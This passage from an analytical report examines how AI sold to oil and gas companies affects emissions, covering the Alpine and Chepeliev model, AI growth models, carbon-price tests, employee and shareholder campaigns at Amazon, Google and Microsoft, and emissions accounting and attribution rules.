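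It is also unclear which period the results apply to. Inside Climate News reports that the team adjusted its findings to match the IEA's projections for 2035, while the news summary describes the results as reflecting the current structure of the world economy. Combining the AI of 2035 with today's energy mix would overstate the increase, because renewables should have a larger share by then. The team says the results indicate a direction and an approximate scale and are not a forecast for a particular year.

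### The authors and their critics

Will and Holly Alpine left Microsoft in 2024 over its work with oil companies and founded the Enabled Emissions Campaign, so they had taken a public position on the question before modelling it. This doesn't make the result wrong; the study was peer reviewed, and Chepeliev is an economist at Purdue University who works on the model behind it. The Alpines' views are most likely to have affected the choice of inputs, because the press reports and company statements about AI leave a lot of room for judgement. Other researchers could test this by running the same model with gains taken only from controlled field trials.

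Jon Koomey, an energy researcher who was not involved in the study, told WIRED that its conclusions seemed solid. He said "nobody yet knows for sure" how the effects of AI on efficiency and on fossil fuel extraction net out, but called the study "a credible attempt to answer that question". His assessment of the method is reasonable, but it does not confirm the gains that the team put into the model.

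Brian Janous, a former colleague of Holly Alpine's at Microsoft who now runs a data-centre developer, told Axios that clean technology "is going to win anyway" and that people should concentrate on using AI to advance it. Holly Alpine's answer is that supporting renewables alone "will not get us" to lower emissions. In the model, this holds unless renewables gain several times as much as fossil fuels. Janous may still be right about the long run, because fossil fuels' advantage in the model comes largely from their present size. Even if he is, cheaper oil could delay the shift to clean technology, and the CO2 released in the meantime would stay in the atmosphere.

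On 2 December 2026 the journalist David Roberts questioned Holly Alpine and Chepeliev about the study in the podcast *At least for now, AI is making climate change worse* (Roberts, 2026). They discussed whether the model undercounts AI's help for renewables, how the size of the fossil fuel sector drives the result, and whether other suppliers would step in if Microsoft stopped serving oil companies. The study's estimate covers AI from every supplier, so it can't show how much emissions would fall if one of them withdrew. If a competitor replaced 80% of what Microsoft provides, Microsoft's withdrawal would prevent only a fifth of the supply its services add, and market displacement would reduce the effect on emissions further.

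### Breakthroughs, methane and data centres

The model does not include breakthroughs in clean technology, such as fusion power or cheap long-term energy storage. Lazarus, who advised on the study, defended this choice to Axios: "There is a lot of AI dreaming out there." Lazarus didn't know how anyone could anticipate and model such advances. Leaving them out is sensible when estimating the effect of existing tools, but it makes the study a poor guide to AI's long-term effect. AI is already producing new results in science and mathematics, and much cheaper storage could greatly change the balance between fossil fuels and renewables.

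A breakthrough in clean energy might not cut emissions by much. Walsh's *Can AI’s climate benefits outweigh its costs?* describes a scenario, tested by MIT professor John Sterman, in which AI halves the cost of new nuclear plants. Nuclear power grew much faster and replaced many coal and gas plants, but it also displaced wind and solar plants that companies would otherwise have built, so the climate benefit was negligible. Energy storage might do better in such a test because it makes wind and solar power more useful instead of competing with them.

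The study also leaves out methane. If methane emissions grew in proportion to fossil fuel output, the effect would be modest. Fossil fuel operations release roughly 120 million tonnes of methane a year, or about 3.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent, so an increase of 1.2–4.8% would add 40 to 160 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent. AI could offset that by finding leaks. Repairs that followed satellite alerts have so far cut emissions by perhaps 10 million tonnes a year, about 2% of the study's lowest net increase. Much larger cuts are possible. TechRepublic cites IEA estimates that existing technology could cut methane from fossil fuels in South and Southeast Asia by more than half, but present policies would cut it by only 10% by 2030.

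Emissions from data centres are also omitted and would raise the total. The two effects can reinforce each other when data centres add to demand for gas and run software that lowers the cost of producing it. For example, Chevron executive Jeff Gustavson told analysts in June 2026 that the company would use some of the computing powered by its Texas gas plant to run its own AI, according to Grist. In the simple formula, an extra unit of demand raises consumption by only e_s / (e_s + e_d), or 0.625 units with the illustrative elasticities, because the higher price leads other customers to use less.

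### Tests with a carbon price

The team also tested whether a carbon price, a charge on each tonne of CO2, would cancel the increase in emissions. These results come from a single news summary, *Artificial intelligence may accelerate oil extraction, but also increase emissions*, so they warrant more caution than the main findings.

| Carbon price per tonne of CO2 | Added cost of burning a barrel of oil | Net effect of AI on emissions |
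|---|---|---|
| $80 | $34 | About +0.7 billion tonnes a year |
| $308 | $132 | About +0.1 billion tonnes a year |

The second column is the carbon price multiplied by 0.43 tonnes per barrel. At a carbon price of $308, the charge would be higher than the price of the oil in most years. Cheaper production then makes little difference to what customers pay, which explains why the effect of AI nearly disappears. The result at $80 is harder to interpret, because 0.7 billion tonnes lies within the range that the team found without a carbon price. Whether the charge reduced the effect of AI depends on the level of AI adoption the team assumed in that run.

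Under a carbon price, a positive number in the table most likely means that emissions fall by less than they would without AI. It does not mean that they rise. A worldwide carbon price of $80 a tonne would probably cut emissions by several billion tonnes a year, far more than AI adds back. A government could also raise the price slightly to offset the effect of AI.

### Models of AI-driven economic growth

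Other researchers have instead modelled how AI could affect emissions by making the whole economy more productive. People would then earn more, buy more and use more energy, even if oil companies got no special benefit from AI.

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added AI to DICE, a well-known model in which economic output causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming reduces output. They calculate industrial emissions as

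E = (1 − Ω) × (σ·K + σ_AI·K_AI)

Here K is ordinary capital, such as factories and vehicles, and K_AI is AI capital, such as data centres. Each σ is the CO2 emitted per dollar of the corresponding type of capital, and declines over time. Ω is the share of emissions that people avoid by using AI, for example to run power grids better. It is set so that AI avoids 3 billion tonnes in 2035, midway between the projections by the IEA and by Stern and colleagues.

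They compared two futures. In one, AI affects growth about as much as earlier computers and communications did, and output per person grows by 2.1% a year instead of slowing to 1.8% by 2100. In the other, AI resembles an industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1%. Climate policy stays weak in both. These are the emissions in 2100, in billions of tonnes a year:

| | AI like earlier computing | AI like an industrial revolution |
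|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Effect of economic growth | +12.8 | +21.2 |
| Effect of computing | +9.9 | +40.4 |
| Savings from uses of AI (remainder) | −8.3 | −12.3 |
| With AI | 76.2 | 111.1 |

The first scenario adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100, and the second adds 0.8°C. To cancel the increase, uses of AI would have to cut the carbon intensity of the whole economy by about 28% in the first scenario and 90% in the second.

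The computing figures are the least convincing part. In the second future, data centres and their equipment alone emit more than the world's energy system does today. That could happen only if they grew enormously and still relied heavily on fossil fuels at the end of the century. Ye and colleagues found that the assumed decline in AI's carbon intensity was a major source of uncertainty about warming here. The growth effect is more credible, although it also depends on the scenario's weak climate policy.

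Sterman and Jennifer Turliuk, who runs Koru Labs, reached a similar conclusion with En-ROADS, a climate simulator developed by MIT Sloan and the organisation Climate Interactive. Walsh reports that if AI eventually raised world output by 25%, expected warming by 2100 would rise from 3.3°C to 3.6°C. Emissions from the electricity AI uses would add only about a tenth of a degree. Sterman calls the larger effect indirect rebound, in which people who save money by using a more efficient product spend it on something else that causes emissions.

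*The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Sterman and Turliuk, 2026) also describes a "carbon debt". If AI adds 1 billion tonnes of emissions a year for ten years and then avoids 1 billion tonnes a year for the next ten, the total over 20 years is zero. But the planet is warmer in the meantime, and the ice that melts and the forests that burn as a result do not come back. An estimate for a single year, such as 2035, doesn't show these effects.

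Neither growth model estimates how much more oil AI brings to market. Ye and colleagues do not treat energy as a separate sector, so their model has no oil price that better drilling could lower. Sterman and Turliuk note that AI helps companies find and produce hydrocarbons more cheaply, which slows the move to clean energy, but their 0.3°C figure comes from higher economic output. In contrast, the 2026 study by Alpine and colleagues changes productivity only within the energy system.

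Adding the results together would still be wrong. An economy-wide productivity gain already includes the gains of oil companies, and a general-equilibrium model already includes some of the growth that cheaper energy causes. The growth models also estimate warming by 2100, whereas Alpine and colleagues estimate annual emissions at one level of adoption. A combined estimate would need a single model that includes both a detailed energy sector and economy-wide growth from AI.

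Climate policy also has a large effect in the growth models. With weak policy, the climate costs of AI cancel about a fifth of its economic benefits in Ye and colleagues' first future and a quarter in the second. With the optimal carbon tax in their model, about $105 a tonne in 2050 in the first future, those shares fall to 3.6% and 1.1%.

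## Employee and investor opposition, and the dispute over who should count the emissions

Since 2019, employees of Amazon, Google and Microsoft have asked their companies to stop helping the oil industry extract more oil and gas. They helped win broad climate pledges, but the limits on oil work itself have been narrow. Google said it would stop building one kind of software, and Microsoft set a condition that some of its largest oil customers could already meet. Shareholders have twice rejected a proposal that Microsoft report on the risks of this work. Part of the disagreement is about accounting, because a technology company's emissions report normally leaves out emissions from the oil that customers produce with its tools.

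### The 2019 letters

Amazon employees began with a shareholder proposal on climate, which about a dozen of them filed in late 2018 for the next annual meeting, using stock they had received from the company. In April 2019, 3,541 employees signed an open letter asking Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, and the board to adopt it. They also asked Amazon to end "all custom solutions specifically designed for oil and gas extraction and exploration", according to the letter as reprinted in Gizmodo's *3,500 Amazon Employees Challenge Jeff Bezos to Take Real Action*. Gizmodo had reported that week on Amazon's oil business, which members of the company's sustainability team seemed not to have known about.

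FOX 13 Seattle's *Amazon's growing ties to oil industry irks some employees* reported that the number of signatures soon passed 4,000. It eventually passed 8,000. Shareholders still voted the proposal down, Fortune (2019) reported. On 20 September 2019, 1,800 Amazon workers walked out as part of a global climate strike, according to Vice.

That month Bezos pledged to make Amazon carbon neutral by 2040, which Greenpeace (2020) attributes to pressure from employees and the public. The pledge did not end the oil contracts. Amazon also published a policy saying it would provide cloud services to energy companies to help them develop renewable energy faster. Amazon thus gave a reason for serving oil companies but set no limit on the work, and Greenpeace found only one Amazon example that involved renewables. In January 2020 employees challenged a company rule on public criticism. A spokesperson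 told Fortune (2020) that Amazon would not let them "publicly disparage or misrepresent the company".

Two days after Microsoft announced a partnership with Chevron and Schlumberger in September 2019, a group of employees published a letter in response, saying "we've been made complicit", according to Engadget's *Microsoft employees protest climate change 'complicity' in open letter* (2019). When asked about the oil contracts at a United Nations youth forum that Saturday, Lucas Joppa, then Microsoft's chief environmental officer, replied, "It's a conversation we're having inside the company," according to the Seattle radio station KUOW.

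More than 1,100 Google employees followed in November with a letter to the chief financial officer, Ruth Porat. Common Dreams (2019) lists their demands, including "Zero contracts to enable or accelerate the extraction of fossil fuels". Google declined to comment, according to Gizmodo Australia.

The three groups' demands were worded differently and would have had quite different effects, although they are often described as the same. Amazon's employees objected to custom tools, so an oil company could have gone on renting ordinary servers and running its own seismic software on them. The Google employees' wording would have covered those servers too if the contract helped with extraction. Microsoft's employees wanted the company to end all its contracts with fossil fuel companies, which would also have stopped it from running their payroll or helping them find methane leaks.

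### What Google stopped doing

Greenpeace published its report on 19 May 2020. It describes 14 relationships between the three cloud companies and the oil industry, and calls for an immediate halt to new machine-learning contracts with oil and gas companies. Google's commitment became widely known through this report. Will Grannis, a managing director at Google Cloud, had said in an interview that Google would not "develop custom AI/ML solutions to facilitate upstream extraction". (Upstream means exploring for oil and gas and producing them.)

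Each part of that phrase narrows the commitment. "Custom" excludes general computing and standard AI services, and "upstream" excludes pipelines, refineries and fuel sales. "Develop" applies to new work, and Greenpeace complained that Google had made no public commitment to wind down its existing contracts. The wording also doesn't clearly cover software that other companies build on Google's cloud. Schlumberger had expanded its agreement with Google in May 2019 to build exploration software this way, which it sells to oil companies.

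Google had already closed its dedicated oil and gas unit and removed oil and gas case studies from its website. The head of that unit, Darryl Willis, a former BP executive, had left in August 2019 to run Microsoft's energy business. The pledge may therefore have confirmed a commercial decision as much as it responded to employees. It is still the clearest limit any of the three companies has accepted, and it does not depend on a customer's promises. But Google doesn't publish a list of its oil contracts, so outsiders have no good way to check whether it is keeping the pledge.

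### Microsoft's energy principles

Microsoft's employees had more access to senior management than employees at other companies. Drilled, a climate news site that co-published an investigation by Grist, describes their efforts using internal documents. In 2017 Holly Alpine and Drew Wilkinson started an employee sustainability group that grew to nearly 10,000 members. At a staff meeting in September 2019, an employee asked the chief executive, Satya Nadella, whether helping oil companies extract more was an ethical use of Microsoft's technology. Nadella answered that these companies were investing in the energy transition. Employees took him to mean that Microsoft's tools saved the companies money, which they could then spend on cleaner energy.

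In January 2020 Microsoft promised to become "carbon negative" by 2030, meaning it would remove more carbon from the air than it emits. Wilkinson recalls that the group was delighted and stopped raising the oil contracts for a while. Greenpeace noted that Microsoft had explicitly said the plan would not include cancelling those contracts. Over the next two years the company announced several more.

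In late 2021 a small group of Microsoft employees wrote a memo to the company's leadership. They calculated that the ExxonMobil deal alone could enable emissions equal to 640% of Microsoft's carbon removal target for that year. The target was about 1 million tonnes, so they probably used 6.4 million tonnes, the same figure as in Chris Adams's calculation on Nextjournal. The group made more than a dozen recommendations, including that Microsoft measure both the increases and the reductions in emissions that its technology enables, and stop building custom tools to increase oil extraction.

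Alpine and two colleagues presented the memo to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, in December 2021. Alpine says Smith agreed with most of it. In March 2022 Microsoft published its energy principles, under which it would build specialised extraction tools only for companies that had committed to net-zero emissions by 2050.

Microsoft's condition turned out to cover only Scopes 1 and 2. A company had to promise to eliminate the emissions from its own sites and purchased energy, but not those from customers burning its oil and gas, which can exceed 85% of the total. For example, an oil company might cause 100 million tonnes of emissions a year, 85 million of it from burning its products. If it eliminated the other 15 million but sold 20% more fuel, it would fully meet the condition even though its total emissions would rise to 102 million tonnes.

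Microsoft also required no interim targets and no proof of progress. The net-zero condition probably excluded few important customers, since ExxonMobil had announced a net-zero ambition for its own operations in January 2022, two months before the principles appeared. Bill Weihl, a former sustainability director at Google and Facebook who founded the campaign group ClimateVoice, called a 2050 target without intermediate steps "essentially meaningless". That is a little harsh, because a public target gives investors and employees something to hold a company to, but it does not restrict the sale of extraction tools in the meantime.

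Employees questioned Willis about the principles in November 2022. He conceded that there was "a lack of standards" for judging net-zero promises and said that including emissions from burning the fuel was "going to be a journey". He also agreed to share a breakdown of the energy division's revenue, from oil extraction to low-carbon power, and a plan to shift that revenue toward low-carbon energy. Alpine says the employees never received either. She also says energy executives told her in December 2023 that Microsoft was not responsible for defining net zero for its customers.

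### Resignations and later campaigns

Holly Alpine resigned on 24 January 2024, along with a colleague who asked Grist for anonymity. She wrote to Smith, Nadella and other executives that maximising oil production with Microsoft's technology was "negating all of our good work". Melanie Nakagawa, the chief sustainability officer, replied the next day that Microsoft continued to uphold the energy principles. Will Alpine also left that year, and the couple have since campaigned from outside the company.

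Microsoft's employees have had more success on other climate issues, including two on which the company could act without giving up a customer. Weihl credits them with encouraging Microsoft to publicly support the 2022 US climate law. They also pressed the company over its membership of trade associations that oppose climate policy, and in 2024 it released an audit of those associations' positions.

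In late 2025, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice asked the company, in a letter to its chief executive, Andy Jassy, to stop supplying custom AI that helps oil and gas companies "drill more oil faster". This is nearly the same demand as in 2019, but it is now one item in a much longer list that also covers data-centre power, layoffs, surveillance and military work. The published version has 1,039 employee signatures, about an eighth of the 2019 total. Support for the oil demand may not have fallen by that much, because some employees who agree with it may object to other parts of the letter or be more afraid of losing their jobs.

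### The shareholder votes at Microsoft

The first shareholder vote on AI for oil and gas took place at Microsoft's annual meeting on 10 December 2024. As You Sow, a non-profit that represents shareholders, filed the proposal on behalf of Will and Holly Alpine (As You Sow, 2024). It asked for a report on the risks to Microsoft of supplying advanced technology "to facilitate new oil and gas development and production". PRI, an investor network backed by the United Nations, published this wording in *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Tools for Oil and Gas*. As You Sow's memo to shareholders, *Report on the Risks of Advanced Technology for Oil and Gas Extraction* (2024), argues that Microsoft discloses too little for investors to judge those risks and lags behind its peers.

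Microsoft's board opposed the oil and gas proposal and the five other shareholder proposals that year, citing existing programmes and safeguards in each area, GeekWire reported. The oil and gas proposal received 9.71% of the votes.

The Alpines submitted a revised proposal for the meeting on 5 December 2025. The new text, reproduced in PRI's *Report on AI and Machine Learning Tools for Oil and Gas Development*, asked about "climate and financial risks to the Company" and dropped the word "new", so the report would also have covered tools for existing fields. The change was sensible because much of the AI in the field trials, such as gas lift software, works on existing wells. As You Sow's *Vote Yes* (2025) argued that this business conflicts with Microsoft's climate strategy and puts the company's value at risk. Support for the proposal fell to 8.75%.

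The table compares the results with those of other shareholder proposals, from Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2024) and Microsoft (2025).

| Subject of the requested report | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI for oil and gas | 9.71% | 8.75% |
| Data operations in human rights hotspots | 32.03% | 27.48% |
| Human rights due diligence | – | 26.34% |
| Sources or use of AI data (different wording each year) | 36.19% | 13.36% |
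| AI misinformation | 18.67% | – |
| Weapons development | 15.26% | – |

Microsoft calculates the percentage of support by dividing the votes for by the total votes for and against. In 2024 that was 499 million out of 5,140 million, or 9.7%. This excludes 59 million abstentions and 1.2 billion shares whose owners had not told their brokers how to vote. As a share of all stock eligible to vote, support was 6.7%. The supporters still held stock worth about $220 billion at the time.

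Comparing proposals within a single year is most useful, because the company is the same and the investors are largely the same. In both 2024 and 2025, human rights proposals received about three times as much support as the oil and gas proposal, which suggests that many shareholders who were willing to vote against the board did not do so on oil and gas. The fall of about one percentage point in support for the oil and gas proposal between the two years means much less, since support for the proposal on human rights hotspots fell by more, both in percentage points and as a share of its earlier vote.

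However, the votes do not measure how many shareholders want Microsoft to keep its oil contracts. The proposal was for a report, and a shareholder could oppose the contracts but consider another report a waste of time. The subject was also risks to Microsoft, not harm to the climate. An investor might believe that the contracts add millions of tonnes of CO2 and still vote no because nobody will make Microsoft pay for it. Voting power is also concentrated in a few large fund managers. If managers with 25% of the votes had all opposed the 2024 proposal, support among everyone else would have been 13%. Even a majority would not have forced Microsoft to act, because such proposals are advisory.

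Under the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, a company can exclude a proposal on much the same subject as one that shareholders recently rejected if support was below 5% after one vote, 15% after two or 25% after three or more. The 9.71% support in 2024 was enough to bring the proposal back in 2025, but the 8.75% in 2025 was below the 15% threshold, so the company could exclude the proposal in 2026.

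Microsoft's next meeting is on 8 December 2026 (Microsoft, *Annual Meeting*, 2026). The ballot includes another human rights proposal, filed by 56 shareholders with more than $300 million in stock (Investor Advocates for Social Justice, *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper*, 2026). The shareholders ask whether customers such as armies misuse Microsoft's technology. Human rights campaigners and the Alpines are raising similar questions about how far a supplier should answer for what its customers do.

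Shareholders may soon find it harder to raise such questions. The SEC has proposed rescinding Rule 14a-8, which requires companies to put qualifying proposals to a vote, according to Mr. CorpGov (2026), in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to make proposals through 2027 (Holloway (2026), in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). It did so in a settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group.

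### Why Scope 3 leaves out what customers do with software

The GHG Protocol's Scope 3 standard doesn't require a technology supplier to count emissions from the extra oil its products help customers produce, as Holly Alpine points out in *The Hidden AI Carbon Emissions That Aren't Being Counted* (Scotten, 2026). But her statement that technology companies "are only required to report on their own operational emissions" is too simple. Companies that follow the standard, including Microsoft, also count emissions from their supply chains and some of the emissions from the use of their products.

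The relevant category of Scope 3's 15 is the use of sold products. In it, companies must count emissions from the energy their products consume and from any fuel they sell. A carmaker therefore counts the petrol that its cars will burn, and ExxonMobil counts the burning of its oil. The maker of a drilling program counts the electricity the program uses, unless the program runs in the maker's own data centre, in which case that electricity is already in its Scope 2. The maker does not count the oil that comes out of the well, because the program does not consume it and the maker does not sell it.

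Drill-bit makers, like software companies, don't count the emissions from oil that their products help extract. This exclusion is reasonable because nearly everything a business buys helps it produce something. A rule that counted every consequence would make a company that sells office chairs to an oil producer responsible for some of the producer's emissions. A workable rule for enabled emissions needs a test that separates drilling software from office chairs, such as whether the supplier designed or marketed the product to increase extraction.

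Suppliers can also publish the benefits of their products without the harms. The Scope 3 standard lets a company estimate the emissions its products help customers avoid, provided it keeps that figure separate from its inventory, but nothing requires it to estimate the emissions its products help customers add. For example, if a supplier's software saved 1 million tonnes a year at power companies and added 3 million at oil companies, the supplier could publish the first figure and omit the second. The employees' 2021 recommendation to measure both would have fixed this without any change to Scopes 1 to 3.

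The optional category in the GHG Protocol's 2026 draft would give willing companies a common place to report enabled emissions. But reporting would make a company look worse than competitors that leave the category blank, which would especially discourage companies with the most oil business. A rule requiring companies to state whether they sell tools for extraction, even without estimating the emissions, would be harder to avoid and much easier to check.

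### Precedents in advertising, advice and banking

Other service industries have faced the same question. Campaigners in British advertising introduced the term "advertised emissions" for those caused by the extra sales that advertising brings. The calculation is

advertised emissions = advertising spending × extra sales per pound spent × emissions per pound of sales

Suppose a £1 million campaign brings in £5 million of extra car sales. At £20,000 each, that is 250 cars. If each emits 30 tonnes over its life, the advertised emissions are 7,500 tonnes. Agencies already estimate extra sales to show clients that their campaigns work, so the main input exists. Technology companies have a similar input when they cite production gains to sell their software. Like the simplest estimates of enabled emissions, the method counts some emissions that would have happened anyway, because some buyers would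 otherwise have bought another brand of car.

"Advised emissions" are those of the projects that lawyers, consultants and other professionals help their clients carry out. They are harder to estimate than advertised emissions. A law firm may be one of twenty advisers on a gas terminal, and nobody measures how much more gas the terminal sells because of the firm's advice. A more practical option is for firms to disclose their clients or the share of their revenue that comes from fossil fuel work. This is close to the breakdown Willis agreed to give Microsoft's employees.

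Banking has gone furthest in agreeing on numbers. In 2023 the Partnership for Carbon Accounting Financials, an industry body, published a method for banks that help companies issue shares and bonds. A bank first works out its share of the client's financing, then counts 33% of the corresponding emissions. The figure is a compromise between members who wanted to count the full amount and others who wanted to count much less. It shows that an industry can agree on a rule for shared responsibility without proving exactly what each participant caused, although such a rule will be partly arbitrary.

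### Three ways to attribute one contract

The choice of rule makes a large difference for the ExxonMobil contract. Greenpeace calculated that burning the full 50,000 barrels of oil equivalent a day, including the gas, would release 7.6 million tonnes of CO2 a year. ExxonMobil would count these emissions in its own Scope 3 whatever Microsoft did.

Microsoft counts none of the emissions under zero attribution, which is the current practice, and would count all of them under full attribution. Shared attribution needs a rule for dividing them, such as an equal split between the two companies or a division by cost. If producing each barrel costs $30, the target volume costs about $550 million a year, and if Microsoft receives $20 million of that, its share by cost is 3.7%. The $30 and $20 million figures are illustrative because the companies have not disclosed the value of the contract.

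The table also shows each result as a share of Microsoft's annual footprint in 2020, which Greenpeace puts at 16 million tonnes. The last column applies an illustrative internal carbon fee of $15 a tonne. Microsoft charges its business groups such a fee for the emissions from their electricity and travel.

| Attribution to Microsoft | Million tonnes a year | Share of 2020 footprint | Internal fee |
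|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0% | $0 |
| Shared by cost | 0.28 | 2% | $4 million |
| Shared equally | 3.8 | 24% | $57 million |
| Full | 7.6 | 48% | $114 million |

The $20 million contract would still be worth having if the fee were based on cost shares, but Microsoft's energy division would lose money on it under an equal split or full attribution. The choice of rule could therefore influence a sales manager more than any statement of principle.

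Critics of full attribution object that it counts the same tonne several times. If Microsoft, Schlumberger, the rig contractor and the bank all count the same 7.6 million tonnes, their reports add up to over 30 million. This is a serious problem for a tax or a cap, where somebody has to pay for each tonne once, but a much weaker objection to disclosure, because Scope 3 double counts by design. For example, carmakers and oil companies already both report the emissions from the petrol that cars burn.

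None of these rules measures how much the contract changed the world's emissions, which depends on what would have happened without it. Greenpeace's estimate of 3.4 million tonnes comes closer because it allows for market displacement, though it still attributes every additional barrel to the technology. An inventory shows what Microsoft is connected to, but predicting the effect of cancelling the contract requires an estimate of the change in emissions that includes what other suppliers would do.

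### Whether another supplier would step in

If Microsoft stopped serving oil companies, they could hire Amazon, buy software from SLB or build their own. With E as the emissions that the supplier's technology adds after market displacement, and r as the share of the technology's effect that others would replace, the reduction from withdrawing is

reduction = E × (1 − r)

If E is 3.4 million tonnes and r is 80%, cancelling the ExxonMobil contract would save about 0.7 million tonnes a year. The saving falls to about 0.3 million tonnes if ExxonMobil would have produced 60% of the barrels without any such technology.

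Nobody has measured how much of a supplier's work for oil companies others would take over if it withdrew, but the share is probably high for ordinary computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 59% of the cloud market in 2020, so even a joint withdrawal would have left other providers. Oil companies also have long experience of running their own supercomputers. After Google's pledge, oil producers had no obvious trouble finding help, and Microsoft announced a series of new partnerships in 2020 and 2021. A system that a supplier has spent years fitting to one company's data would probably take longer to replace. A co-founder of Microsoft's employee group argued in Fortune (2024) that Microsoft sells more advanced technology to the fossil fuel industry than all other vendors combined. If that is right, competitors could not replace all of its work quickly. But a delay avoids fewer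 emissions than it seems to, because the oil stays in the ground and the company may produce it later.

The argument is also weaker when several suppliers use it at once. Amazon and Microsoft can each say that the other would take its place, but neither could do so if both withdrew. Employees at all three companies were asking for something close to a joint withdrawal. If a joint withdrawal lowered r from 80% to 30%, the saving in the example would rise from 0.7 to 2.4 million tonnes. Competitors that agreed to refuse certain customers might breach competition law, so a joint limit set by a government would be safer. According to Scotten, no national or international policies currently cover how the oil and gas sector uses AI.

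Some employees' objections do not depend on r. They objected to being made complicit, and a person can refuse to take part in something harmful even if someone else would do it instead. An emissions inventory does not depend on r either. An airline, for example, counts the fuel it burns even though another airline would have carried most of the passengers.

### Customer responsibility and energy demand

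The case for holding only the oil company responsible is that it decides where to drill, takes the financial risk and sells the oil, while a cloud company that rents out servers may not know what runs on them. Clara Vondrich of the consumer group Public Citizen replies, in the group's *New Peer-Reviewed Study Finds that AI Boosts Fossil Fuels More than Renewables*, that oil companies "are not simply using publicly available AI tools" but buying products designed to speed up production. Her reply is convincing for the ExxonMobil contract, in which the two companies announced a production target together, but much less so for a general cloud contract.

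This distinction is becoming harder to apply. In 2019 an oil company that wanted AI for its reservoirs usually needed someone to build it. ADNOC's 2026 agreement with OpenAI uses a general platform with which ADNOC can build agents for field development. A supplier could therefore keep a promise not to build custom extraction tools and still provide most of their functions. Restricting how customers use the platform, for example by barring them from planning new wells with it, would close this gap. But the supplier would have to monitor its customers' work, and many customers would resist because they have good reasons to keep that work confidential.

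Microsoft's defence is mainly about energy demand. In August 2026 a spokesperson told Inside Climate News that progress on decarbonisation must balance "today's energy needs with the innovation required for tomorrow". People do need oil and gas today, and a sudden large cut in supply would hurt those who can least afford higher prices. But if Microsoft's tools disappeared, other producers would replace much of the lost oil, just as oil produced with the tools displaces some of theirs. This weakens Microsoft's defence, but it also reduces the emissions that withdrawing the tools would avoid.

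Nadella's argument that savings help oil companies invest in cleaner energy could be tested by tracking whether they spend the savings on wind farms, new wells or dividends. Devon planned to turn its efficiency gains into free cash flow, which it can pay out to shareholders. Microsoft could support Nadella's claim by making low-carbon investment a condition of its contracts, but under the energy principles it only asked for a distant target.

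### Restrictions and methane work

A broad restriction could stop work that lowers emissions. In 2024, Stand.earth asked Microsoft to end its contracts with oil and gas companies. Greenpeace mainly wanted an end to contracts that aid exploration or increase production, but in the same report it also wanted suppliers to phase out all AI and cloud services for the industry. Taken literally, Stand.earth's demand and Greenpeace's broader one would both cover software that finds leaks.

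If a supplier leaves, the lost emissions cuts could be large. At 28 tonnes of CO2 equivalent per tonne of methane, the 3.4 million tonnes in Greenpeace's estimate equal about 121,000 tonnes of methane. A leak of one tonne an hour releases 8,760 tonnes a year, so stopping 14 such leaks for a year would offset the contract's estimated emissions. A supplier whose software reliably did that would do more good by staying than by leaving, unless the customer could buy the leak detection elsewhere. Satellite monitoring would continue either way, because UNEP and NASA don't need an oil company's permission to look for methane plumes.

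Restricting tools by purpose rather than by customer would remove most of this conflict. A supplier could keep selling leak detection and flare control while refusing to interpret seismic surveys or choose well locations. Amazon's employees made roughly this distinction in 2019.

Contracts are harder to assess when the same tool can both cut emissions and raise production. ExxonMobil expected one Microsoft system to detect leaks and increase output, and both uses would need largely the same sensors and data storage. Gas lift software can save fuel at one well and raise output at another. For such tools, a supplier could ask the customer to estimate both effects before signing and report them afterwards. Output growth of one or two percent can cancel even a 25% cut in site emissions, so many tools sold as efficiency software would probably raise emissions overall, while leak detectors would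 usually lower them.
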